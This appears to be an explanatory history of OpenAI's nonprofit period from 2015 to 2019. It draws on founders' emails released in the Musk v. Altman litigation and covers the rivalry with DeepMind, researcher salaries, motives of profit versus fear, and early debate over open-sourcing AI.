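# OpenAI as a nonprofit, 2015–2019, and its rivalry with Google DeepMind

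## OpenAI, DeepMind and the court case behind the documents

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Eleven people founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Four of them matter most to its early history: Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator; Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX and gave much of the early money; Greg Brockman, previously chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe; and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher who left Google to join. They said they wanted AI to benefit humanity as a whole, and that a laboratory with no duty to earn anyone a return could concentrate on that. In March 2019, a year after Musk had left the board, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a company that took on most of the staff and could pay investors a return up to a fixed cap. The nonprofit's board controlled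 it. (A more conventional corporation took its place in October 2025, with the nonprofit holding about a quarter.)

OpenAI's founders hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and feared that others would build it first. AGI is a hypothetical AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. Nobody had built one in 2015, and researchers disagreed widely about how far off it was. The founders were worried because they believed that whoever built it first might gain an advantage nobody could later undo.

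Training AI systems takes compute, or processing power, mostly on graphics chips (GPUs). The term also refers to the cost of that power. Google owned a great deal of compute, but a charity has to rent it or persuade somebody to donate it.

A charitable nonprofit in the United States has no owners and issues no shares. It can charge for its work, pay competitive salaries and end the year with a surplus, but the law forbids it to distribute that surplus to founders, directors or donors. It relies on gifts and its own earnings because it cannot raise capital as a start-up does, by selling a stake in future profits. It may, however, control a company that has investors, as OpenAI began doing in 2019.

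### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. It became known for programs that learned to play old Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen. DeepMind needed a rich backer to pay its researchers and supply compute, as OpenAI later would. Facebook and Musk both courted it, but Google bought it in January 2014 for a price that reports put between $400 million and $650 million. Musk had already invested in DeepMind, so he knew something about the company before he helped found OpenAI.

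DeepMind stayed separate from Google Brain, the Google AI laboratory where Sutskever had worked, until the two merged as Google DeepMind in 2023. People at OpenAI could use "Google" and "DeepMind" almost interchangeably when discussing the competition, which makes the distinction easy to miss.

In October 2015, two months before OpenAI's launch, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion at the board game Go by five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four to one. Google had set up an AI ethics board after buying DeepMind, but neither company would reveal who sat on it, so outsiders who distrusted Google's intentions had little reason to change their minds.

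OpenAI's own main dates, from the first proposal to Microsoft's investment, are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman emails Musk to propose an AI project |
| December 2015 | OpenAI announces itself as a nonprofit |
| April 2016 | OpenAI releases its first software, Gym |
| August 2017 | An OpenAI program beats a professional at the video game Dota 2 |
| September 2017 | Talks among the founders about a for-profit company break down |
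| February 2018 | Musk leaves the board |
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces the language model GPT-2 and withholds the full version |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces OpenAI LP |
| July 2019 | Microsoft commits $1 billion |

### Profit or mutual fear

Racing means working faster or on a larger scale than one otherwise would, to beat a rival or keep up with one. Even people who agree that AI laboratories are racing disagree about why.

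One explanation is profit. Investors want returns, companies compete for customers, and caution costs money without bringing any in. The other is a failure to coordinate, which can happen without greed. Suppose each laboratory would prefer that everyone went slowly, but believes that a rival would use AGI badly or build it carelessly. Slowing down alone would then let the rival build it first. So each laboratory speeds up and takes the others' speed as proof that it was right to worry, and they all go faster than any of them wanted.

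If profit drives the race, putting AI in the hands of charities or governments ought to slow it. But a charity will race as hard as a company does if the cause is fear, and slowing down then requires agreements that rivals can check.

That is why OpenAI's first years deserve close study. For more than three years, it had no shareholders and set itself up as a rival to Google, a publicly traded company. Did that rivalry drive OpenAI's urgency before anyone there sought profit? Was the change of 2019 caused by the cost of compute, the wish to keep up with Google, or something else, such as a founder's ambition for control or wealth?

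The test is imperfect. OpenAI had no investors to please, but Google did, so any fear OpenAI had of Google was partly a result of Google's pursuit of profit. We can also infer little about what individuals wanted from OpenAI's legal form, because a founder of a charity may hope for a fortune later or care more about power than money. The cost of compute is also hard to separate from racing as an explanation, since how much compute a laboratory needs depends on whom it means to keep up with.

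### Musk v. Altman

Arguments about motive usually stall for lack of private evidence. Here there is an unusual amount, because Musk sued.

Musk first sued Altman and OpenAI in a California state court on 29 February 2024, accusing them of abandoning the founding mission for profit. He withdrew that suit in June and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. The new case had grown to twenty-six claims by March 2025, when the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarised it in an order. Musk's co-plaintiffs were xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member. The defendants included Altman, Brockman, OpenAI, Microsoft and California's attorney general.

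Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused that month to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on, but she offered a quick trial of the core dispute. According to Fortune (2025), the outcome would depend on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, a legal arrangement that binds the recipient to the gift's charitable purpose. (Fortune put the donations at around $45 million; most reports from 2026 say $38 million.) OpenAI asked her to decide the case without a trial. She declined in January 2026, writing that the evidence on the trust was unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

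Musk dropped his fraud claims days before the trial. According to AI Law Wiki, that left two claims against OpenAI and its founders: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). A claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach also went to trial, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. The nine jurors were advisory, so the judge could adopt or ignore their verdict. She had split the trial in two, with the jury hearing only about liability and the judge hearing about remedies alone. According to Daniel Schrager, who covered the case for the Daily Journal, the remedies part began on 18 May, while the jury was still deliberating. The first witness was an expert who attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's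 gifts. An hour into his testimony, the clerk interrupted to say that the jury had reached a verdict.

The jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) gives the limit as three years. Three years before the federal complaint was August 2021, more than two years after OpenAI announced the capped-profit company. The jury answered only two of the verdict form's eight questions, both about time limits, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). The form instructed jurors who answered yes to skip the rest, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, whether anyone had been unjustly enriched, or whether Microsoft had helped. They also never considered OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival AI business.

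Some coverage is imprecise about the verdict. MLex's summary says the jury found that OpenAI "did not breach" the trust, which is a much stronger statement than the jury's actual finding about lateness. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict from the bench the same day. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" on lateness, Michigan Public (2026) reported. A written order followed on 20 May. The court has not ruled on why OpenAI changed its structure, so neither side can cite the outcome as such a ruling.

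As of December 2026, the latest reports indicate that Musk has promised to appeal but has not yet done so. He announced the appeal on the day of the verdict, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him calling Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge". But a losing party can normally appeal only once a court has disposed of the whole case, and she had set aside a second batch of claims, mainly about competition law, for later. On 19 May Musk's lawyers asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which Rule 54(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows where there is no good reason to wait. Mondaq's Chinese-language *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, the fullest account of what came next, reports that as of 10 August she had not granted the request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. On 26 November Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas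 de Musk* (2026) reported only that he had said he would appeal. An autumn filing would be easy to miss in a case this busy, so he may have appealed since August.

Infobae also says the judge closed the case, but that seems true only of the claims tried in the spring. In June she expressed doubt that the remaining claims could succeed, given the fierce competition in AI, but asked for fuller argument instead of dismissing them. On 1 July she appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate the antitrust and other claims (MLex, *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI*, 2026).

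If Musk does get to the appeal court, his prospects look modest, as Gonzalez Rogers herself suggested. The question of when a claim expired is largely factual, and appeal judges seldom overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. The jury was also unusual in being only advisory. Advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, the law professor Shari Diamond told Isaiah Poritz for Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), though having one may still make the result look more legitimate.

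Two other lawsuits are easy to confuse with this one. In one, xAI accused OpenAI of inducing an xAI engineer to steal trade secrets. A San Francisco judge dismissed that suit in June 2026 (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), and any appeal would not concern the nonprofit. In the other, Musk's companies are suing OpenAI in Texas over its deal to put ChatGPT on the iPhone, with a trial due in March 2027.

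### How the documents came out

OpenAI released the first of the founders' emails in March 2024, within a week of the state suit, when it put a handful on its website to answer Musk's accusations. In November 2024 Musk's lawyers attached a much larger set to their amended federal complaint, and most of what outsiders know about the founders' thinking in 2015 and 2016 comes from these exhibits. OpenAI replied in December with a second post and more emails, which it presented as proof that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. More documents were unsealed in January 2026, including extracts from Brockman's private journal. The trial in April and May added sworn testimony and hundreds of pieces of evidence.

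This is a lot of material, but nobody assembled it to answer a historian's questions. In an American civil case, each side must give the other relevant documents, but the public sees only those that somebody attaches to a filing, shows at trial or chooses to post. Musk's lawyers had a strong incentive to pick messages in which Altman and Brockman sounded devoted to the nonprofit or privately tempted to leave it, while OpenAI had the same incentive to pick those in which Musk demanded control. A message that helped neither side may remain unpublished, so the absence of a remark from the published emails is weak evidence that nobody made it.

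Remarks about Google are probably less distorted than remarks about the founders' sincerity, because the parties were not fighting over whether OpenAI feared DeepMind. But both sides looked better if the founders had acted out of alarm for humanity, so neither stood to gain by publishing something that made the alarm look like a pretext. Because Google was not a party to the case, the exhibits are poor evidence of what DeepMind was doing, though they are good evidence of what OpenAI's founders believed about it. The judge also ruled that existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity, was outside the scope of the trial, which left witnesses little room to explain a fear that several founders had professed.

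The documents also have gaps, because the parties blacked out names and passages. For example, the public has seen only OpenAI (2025)|a redacted version of OpenAI's October 2025 request for a ruling without trial. Only the extracts from Brockman's journal are available. When authors and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright asked for the journal itself, the company called the demand a "severe invasion of privacy", Law360 reported in February 2026.

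Both sides have published an email that Sutskever sent to Musk and Altman on 20 September 2017, on behalf of himself and Brockman, but the two copies differ in wording. Sutskever wrote that while he and Brockman were considering a final commitment to a new company, they had realised they had made a mistake by keeping important concerns from Musk and Altman. In the court exhibit, they were considering that commitment "given the non-solicit agreement", a promise not to recruit one another's staff. The copy that OpenAI later put on its website has "even the non-solicit agreement", in brackets. The first wording makes the agreement a circumstance that bore on their decision, while the second makes it one of the things they were thinking of signing, so they sound more compliant. The most likely cause is a copying error, and the difference has no bearing on Google. But outsiders cannot tell which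 version Sutskever typed, so an interpretation of the 2017 talks that depended on that word would be unreliable.

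## The founders' emails of 2015 and 2016

### Altman's proposal

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He therefore thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first, and asked about Y Combinator starting a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought many of the field's top fifty or so people would join. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, the staff would earn "startup-like compensation if it works", and the project would obey and actively support regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. The wording of both messages is the same in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation posted on the forum LessWrong, and in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a separate transcription of the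 court document.

With the unstated steps filled in, Altman's argument runs like this:

1. Nobody can stop humanity from developing AI, so somebody will do it first.
2. Unless someone else makes a serious attempt, that will probably be Google.
3. The world would be worse off if Google came first than if a nonprofit did.
4. A new laboratory could recruit people good enough to beat Google.
5. Founding that laboratory would not itself make the outcome worse.
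6. Therefore Y Combinator should found it.

Altman wrote that AI could not be stopped and described his hopes for recruitment, but he seems to have taken the rest of his argument for granted. He gave no reason to distrust Google in particular, though Musk hardly needed one. He also went straight from saying that AI could not be stopped to arguing for building it first, without addressing whether people could slow it down. That question matters a great deal if the aim is to gain time to make the technology safe.

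The assumption that a new laboratory would do no harm now looks like the weakest in the email, because a well-funded rival gives Google's researchers a reason to hurry.

The founders might then hasten what they wanted to prevent. Neither Altman nor Musk raised this possibility in the published emails of 2015 and early 2016. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is awkward here, since the United States built the atomic bomb largely out of fear that Germany would build one first, and continued after learning that Germany was not close to having one.

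Altman may have been tailoring his pitch, because he wanted the support of a rich man who already worried about Google. Still, this argument started the conversation, and within a month the two men were planning a laboratory around it.

On 24 June Altman sent Musk the plan. The mission was now to "create the first general AI" and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed, and seemingly safest, version of the future. Seven to ten people would start work in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

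In a month, Altman had gone from wanting somebody other than Google to be first to wanting his own group to be first. He also wanted regulation, but he wanted to found the competitor first. He had been working on a letter about regulation and proposed to hold it back until the laboratory was under way, when he expected more people to support it.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk gives a different account of how OpenAI began. He testified in April 2026 that he had once asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Musk, Page said that would be fine so long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* reports that Musk told the court OpenAI exists because of that remark. He had wondered what the opposite of Google would be and settled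 on an open-source nonprofit.

Published accounts date the quarrel two years apart. *The control key* (2023), by Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson in Time magazine, places it at Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) places it at his 44th birthday party, also in Napa Valley, in July 2015.

If Isaacson is right, the quarrel came before Google bought DeepMind. That would fit Fortune (2023), where Musk urges Hassabis soon after the party not to sell to Google. But if the party was in July 2015, Altman had already proposed the laboratory and Musk had agreed to his plan. Page's insult might then have strengthened Musk's commitment, but it could not have given anyone the idea for the laboratory. Both accounts have the same setting, which suggests that one has the wrong year. Or there may have been two quarrels, since Isaacson describes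 Musk raising the dangers of AI almost obsessively during late-night talks at Page's house.

On either date, the earliest proposal in the published emails is Altman's, and none of the messages in the archive from May 2015 to February 2016 mentions Page. This is only weak evidence against the claim that Page's remark led to OpenAI's founding, because the parties published their emails selectively. But it means the claim rests mostly on what Musk said years later, when he was trying to win a lawsuit.

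Musk also had an older grievance. Isaacson says Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it, then described the company to Page. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, suggests that Musk's boasting about the investment may have helped prompt Google to buy DeepMind. Musk's own bid for DeepMind failed, and he turned against Hassabis in 2014. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute.

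Musk may have founded OpenAI because he could not have DeepMind. The timing fits, but it would fit equally well if he had tried to buy DeepMind to keep it away from Page. I doubt that outsiders can tell these motives apart, and Musk may not have separated them himself.

### The billion-dollar figure

By October 2015 Altman was discussing a $100 million commitment with Musk, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), which mostly paraphrases the trial exhibits. Altman hoped Gates would donate but expected nothing from Mark Zuckerberg, because Facebook had its own AI lab. He also suggested a safety board, with himself and Musk as its first members, to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk replied that governance was critical, because he did not want to fund something that later went in the wrong direction.

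On 20 November, Altman proposed a Delaware nonprofit named YC AI. He, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board and later elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk objected that this sounded like a subsidiary of Y Combinator, and he disliked paying staff partly in Y Combinator stock. He wrote that a "standard C corp" (an ordinary American business corporation with shareholders) "with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better.

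Two days later Brockman sent Musk a draft of the public announcement. He hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group, collaborate widely, and shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company winning. He added that this was the best way to become a leading research institution, so neutrality also had a competitive purpose. Even so, his tone was very different from Altman's in May.

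Musk liked the draft, apart from the funding figure. He wrote that they needed a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. When OpenAI published this email, it confirmed that Altman and Brockman had originally planned to raise $100 million.

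In this email, Musk based the $1 billion figure on what Google and Facebook were spending, not on what the research would cost, because he was worried about how OpenAI would sound to the people it wanted to hire. The private budget was much smaller. According to The Verge's summary of the exhibit, Musk agreed in February 2016 to give $20 million a year for three years, with $10 million a year from Altman and $5 million a year from others. That totals about $105 million, close to what Altman and Brockman first had in mind.

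### The contest for researchers

"The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," Musk told Altman on 8 December, referring to the announcement. In his draft of the opening, he warned that the pay would be low compared with other offers and said he hoped the best people would care more about the goal and the structure.

On the morning of the launch, 11 December, Altman wrote that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had recruited. Its people were already cornering recruits at NIPS, the field's main annual conference. Altman wanted to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year before the offers arrived. Musk first asked whether Sutskever had given a firm yes. Altman replied that he had, and that the others were in good spirits and saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. That afternoon Musk congratulated the new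 team and wrote that their rivals outmanned and outgunned them "by a ridiculous margin", but that he liked the odds.

Altman was passing on a rumour about DeepMind's intentions, and the emails do not show how many counteroffers followed. But Google did try hard to keep Sutskever. Musk testified that Page and Sergey Brin, Google's other founder, repeatedly tried to persuade Sutskever to stay, and that Page never spoke to Musk again after Sutskever left. Brockman's email of 21 February 2016, which contains the best surviving evidence on pay, also mentions the sums Google had offered Sutskever.

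Brockman was making the first full-time offers since the launch and wanted advice. The founding team had started on $175,000 each. The day after the announcement, OpenAI had added $100,000 to everyone's salary and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers. Brockman listed what other companies were paying or offering. Some of his entries gave only a first name, but the people are easy to identify:

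| Researcher | Employer or bidder | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | DeepMind, offer | $250,000 in total; he thought he could get $300,000 |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook, spoken offer | About $1.25 million |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook, current pay | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google Brain, current pay | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock |
| Unnamed people | Apple, offers | $550,000 in cash, presumably plus stock |
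| Founding team | OpenAI | $275,000, plus Y Combinator stock |
| New recruits | OpenAI | $175,000, plus a bonus of about $125,000 in cash or stock |

The bonus depended on performance and could fall to nothing or rise well above $125,000. Tulloch, who was close to accepting, would have taken a pay cut from $800,000 to about $300,000. Brockman wondered whether to tell him to come only if he was excited enough to accept that. OpenAI paid interns $9,000 a month. Facebook paid the same and provided free housing, and Brockman thought he might have lost an intern candidate over the difference.

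The highest offer on the list was an unwritten one from Facebook. The only DeepMind offer was lower than a founding salary at OpenAI after the December raise. Fear of DeepMind led OpenAI to raise pay, but DeepMind was not obviously the company that had made AI researchers expensive. Facebook, Google and Apple were all bidding for the same small group, so OpenAI would have faced high salaries even if nobody there had been afraid of Hassabis.

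Fear of DeepMind affected how far OpenAI was willing to go. Early on 22 February, Musk answered Brockman, "Let's go higher." He wrote that they would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind", and that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In another February email, Altman told Musk that the laboratory would need more money than he had budgeted, because of salaries in the field and the speed at which Musk wanted to grow.

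On 19 February Musk had written of his fear that DeepMind would create "a deep mind", by which he seems to have meant something like AGI. He thought the chance was rising every year and would likely pass 10% within two to three years, though it might not pass 50%. He wanted OpenAI to work with a "high sense of urgency" and achieve something significant within six to nine months, so that talented people would take notice. He also told his colleagues that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them.

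That may be sensible advice for a single company, but if DeepMind had followed it too, each laboratory would have sped up to match progress the other had not yet made.

Sutskever's reply was much calmer. Musk had suggested that AI researchers were taking surprisingly long to work out concepts, which didn't sound very hard to him. Sutskever answered that concepts were only one of several unsolved problems. Systems also had to learn without labelled examples, apply what they learned from one task to another, and keep learning over a lifetime. Researchers were also doing "pretty badly" with language. He expected a result that was significant by conventional standards within Musk's deadline, because the staff were very good, but thought that anything that changed the field would take longer.

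He also thought the field was held back mainly by a lack of key ideas, and that "powerful ideas are produced by top people". Large clusters of computers were well worth having but mattered less. Computers might also be too slow, though nobody could tell yet. If he was right, the way to compete with Google in early 2016 was to hire people, and a charity with rich donors could just about do that. Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, defended sharing research partly because it helped recruitment. Nothing in these emails suggests that the founders yet thought they needed billions of dollars for compute.

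### What they were afraid of

Musk and Altman professed two fears about Google. One was that a careless company would build a system nobody could control. The other was that the system would work, and whoever owned it could dictate to everyone else. The emails about DeepMind are mostly about the second fear.

In November 2015 Musk wanted to name the laboratory Freemind. He told Altman that the name would suggest digital intelligence freely available to all, the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In another exchange, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails (2026), Brockman proposed Axon, AI Summer and Difference Engine instead. Musk thought Axon was the best of the three but sounded too much like Exxon. By February 2016 his joke about the ring had become a more serious concern, and he wrote that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule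 the world philosophy".

Musk gave no evidence that DeepMind held such a philosophy, and he did not make clear whether the dangerous mind would be the machine's, Hassabis's or Google's. PC Gamer asks whether the founders distrusted Hassabis personally or simply did not want Google to control AGI. Musk's clearest statement came in April 2016, when a New York Times columnist's assistant asked him to respond to Zuckerberg, who had dismissed his fears as hysterical. Musk wrote that AI's power should be widely distributed "and not controlled by any one company or person ..."

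Altman had similarly linked safety to distribution in June 2015, when he called the distributed future the safest one. Both men expected much of the safety to come from spreading AI widely. On this view, Google was dangerous even if its engineers were careful, because it was still a single company. Persuading Google to behave better would therefore not easily solve the problem.

But this argument applies to any winner, including a nonprofit. Under Altman's first plan, five rich men, including himself and Musk, would have made the hardest decisions about AGI. They would presumably have answered that five people were better than one, and that they meant to give the technology away. Somebody at Google could have made similar promises, and OpenAI stood out in these emails mostly for its founders' confidence in their own intentions.

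The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes pretrial evidence that Altman and Musk agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than the profit-driven companies under Page and Brin (Google) and Zuckerberg (Facebook).

### Whether anyone wanted profit

Were the founders secretly hoping for the same rewards as everyone else in Silicon Valley? The answer depends on whose rewards one means.

OpenAI had no investors. Under its articles of incorporation, it was not organised for "the private gain of any person".

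The best evidence against this is Musk's suggestion of a C corp. In its December 2024 post, OpenAI quoted him as saying that the structure did not seem optimal and that a C corp would probably be better. But OpenAI left out the sentence in between, where Musk objected that Y Combinator stock together with a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". He seems to have been worried about how to pay staff, not how to reward shareholders.

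Musk also seems to have soon changed his mind. In another November email, for which The Verge gives no day, he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", meaning a tax-exempt charity. He hoped it would eventually earn more than it spent, but the surplus would go into its reserves. He began that email by praising a call with Brockman, and Brockman's email of 22 November also mentions a call. If it was the same one, Musk abandoned the C corp within about two days.

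OpenAI is right that Musk had no objection in principle to a company. Quartz (2026) reports that he said under oath he would have accepted a small for-profit subsidiary "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog". But a two-day-old idea about the corporate form is poor evidence that he founded OpenAI to make money for investors. Brockman did not object to revenue either. He told Musk in May 2016 that it was fine for companies to make money from AI, and that OpenAI might do so one day, as a charity is free to do.

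Personal wealth is harder to dismiss as a motive. In his first email, Altman promised staff start-up pay "if it works", which would have made them richer if they beat Google. A month later he removed that incentive. Researchers would still have "significant financial upside", but it would come from shares in the start-ups that Y Combinator funded, so it would be "uncorrelated to what they build". He hoped this would eliminate some of the conflict of interest.

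Brockman estimated that Y Combinator stock worth $125,000 at the start would be worth about $750,000 in eight years, when staff would be able to sell it. He calculated the starting value by taking 20% off the future value for each year. The $125,000 bought 0.12% of the stock. If the founding team's 0.25% was measured in the same way, it was worth around $260,000 at the start and perhaps $1.5 million later. The starting value would nearly double the value of a $275,000 salary. Brockman warned that nobody could value the stock exactly.

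This makes the pay cuts less impressive than they first appear, but does not eliminate them. Zaremba apparently turned down far more from Facebook. Tulloch was considering a drop of more than 60%, with his bonus at its standard value. Goodfellow had said that money was not his main concern, although he wanted to be able to buy a house. Schulman probably took no cut at all compared with his DeepMind offer. These researchers cared about being well paid, but several could have made more money elsewhere. Wealth does not explain why they chose OpenAI, let alone why they should have hurried once they were there.

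The emails contain less evidence about whether the founders themselves hoped to get rich. Musk was already extremely rich and was offering to give money away. Altman ran Y Combinator and wanted the laboratory to begin inside it and pay its staff in Y Combinator stock, so he had an interest in the arrangement even if he had none in OpenAI's profits. Brockman listed himself and Sutskever among the "special cases" on pay, without giving the terms. One of the founders may have privately imagined a fortune, but no message from these months describes such a hope, and a person who mainly wanted to get rich from AI in 2015 had much easier ways to do it.

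The founders' wish to lead is plain from the beginning. Altman wanted to create the first general AI, and Brockman wanted a leading research institution. Musk wanted to win, and he wanted a say over where his money went two years before he bid for control of OpenAI. None of this required a profit motive. The wish to lead is also hard to separate from the fear of Google, because the founders' answer to that fear was to build general AI first, and either motive would have led them to write much the same emails.

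These emails weaken the case that OpenAI raced purely out of fear, but they do not show that profit was the motive instead. Judging by them, rivalry with Google came before any plan to reward investors. It affected whom OpenAI hired, what it paid them, and how much money it claimed to have. But the urgency came mostly from Musk. Brockman asked for guidance and followed it, while Sutskever explained why the problems would take time.

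Musk was not convinced that the rest of OpenAI shared his urgency. In December 2016 he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that he doubted OpenAI was on a path to catch up. He wrote that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been "the wrong move" because the "sense of urgency is not as high". He still had the same reason to hurry as in February, but he had begun to think that fear of DeepMind was not enough to make a nonprofit move as fast as a company.

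## What OpenAI announced, researched and released, 2015–2019

### The launch statement

Musk complained in private that OpenAI lacked urgency, and its founders expressed little in public. In the launch statement that OpenAI (2015) published on 11 December, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. Donors had committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. They did not mention Google, DeepMind or any other competitor. They wanted OpenAI to become "a leading research institution", which implied competition, but only indirectly.

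Musk and Altman had exchanged drafts of the opening paragraphs three days earlier. Both drafts, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, described a laboratory "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". The published wording was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which turned out to be riskier because a charity with no obligation to shareholders can still need money.

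Two other changes made OpenAI sound less like a competitor. Musk's draft had warned against letting the power of digital intelligence become "overly concentrated", and Altman's against leaving AI "in the hands of the few". The published statement dropped these warnings and kept only the positive point that AI should be broadly and evenly distributed. Both drafts had also included Musk's warning that others would pay more. The final version replaced it with "the work is difficult", which removed the last hint that anyone else was trying to hire the same people. The emails do not show who made these changes, but the changes fit Brockman's wish to enter the field as a neutral group.

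OpenAI's launch statement originally said that AI should be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced that wording on the day of the launch, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it a day later. The version now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible". Somebody presumably edited the page later, but the reason is unclear. The original safety condition matters a little because critics soon accused the founders of forgetting safety when they promised openness.

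The founders were less diplomatic in interviews. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that OpenAI was not "a for-profit company, like a Google", and that its work would be "useable by everyone instead of useable by, say, just Google". It was not public that Altman was raising salaries the week of the launch because he expected DeepMind to try to poach OpenAI's staff.

### Openness and its critics

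In the launch statement, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. Altman went further in the interview with Levy, promising that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. He argued that many AIs, controlled by many people, would keep one another in check. Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Musk said the founders had debated that question quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good and could together contain the bad ones. He said that if there were only one overwhelmingly powerful AI, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or the wrong people controlled it.

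The best-known objection appeared six days after the launch, in Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Alexander, a blogger, thought Levy had asked about the wrong villain. Anyone who could reliably use the first superhuman AI for evil would have to know how to control it, and Alexander didn't expect anyone to know that. He worried instead about Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first and would skip the years of testing that Dr. Good wants to do before she switches her system on. Dr. Amoral would therefore win any fair race. Dr. Good's only hope is a head start long enough to finish testing, which she might get if the best researchers all joined her. If she publishes her methods as she goes, Dr. Amoral can download them and she loses her head start.

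This argument assumes that AI will have a "hard takeoff", going from feeble to superhuman too fast for anyone to react, and that such a system would be difficult to control. Alexander thought a hard takeoff plausible because evolution took many millions of years to get from animals like cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He conceded that OpenAI's plan made good sense if progress was slow and control was easy. But he thought it would be far worse for OpenAI to be wrong about this than for him to be, because openness might kill everyone, while secrecy might make one company too powerful.

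Alexander had also talked to people in the field and had the impression that competition was heating up. He suspected that the founders had read the same books he had and knew the risks, and that openness was "an act of desperation", a gamble that academics and volunteers would help a latecomer catch up in the race. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a later post on LessWrong, argued more directly that a close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it would be alone, and that by sharing its results OpenAI was helping to create still more competitors, some of whom might not care about safety at all.

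On 2 January 2016 somebody sent Alexander's post to Musk, warned that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might increase the risk to the world, and asked for his counter-arguments. The sender's name is blacked out in the court exhibit, which makes the warning harder to judge, because one from a rival who might benefit if OpenAI shared less would deserve more suspicion than one from a disinterested friend.

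Musk forwarded the message within minutes. Sutskever replied to him, Altman and Brockman, and accepted most of Alexander's reasoning. He agreed that if a hard takeoff was coming and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He therefore expected OpenAI to share less as AI got closer. He took the organization's name to mean that the world would share in the benefits of AI once it was built, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy for the moment "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's message.

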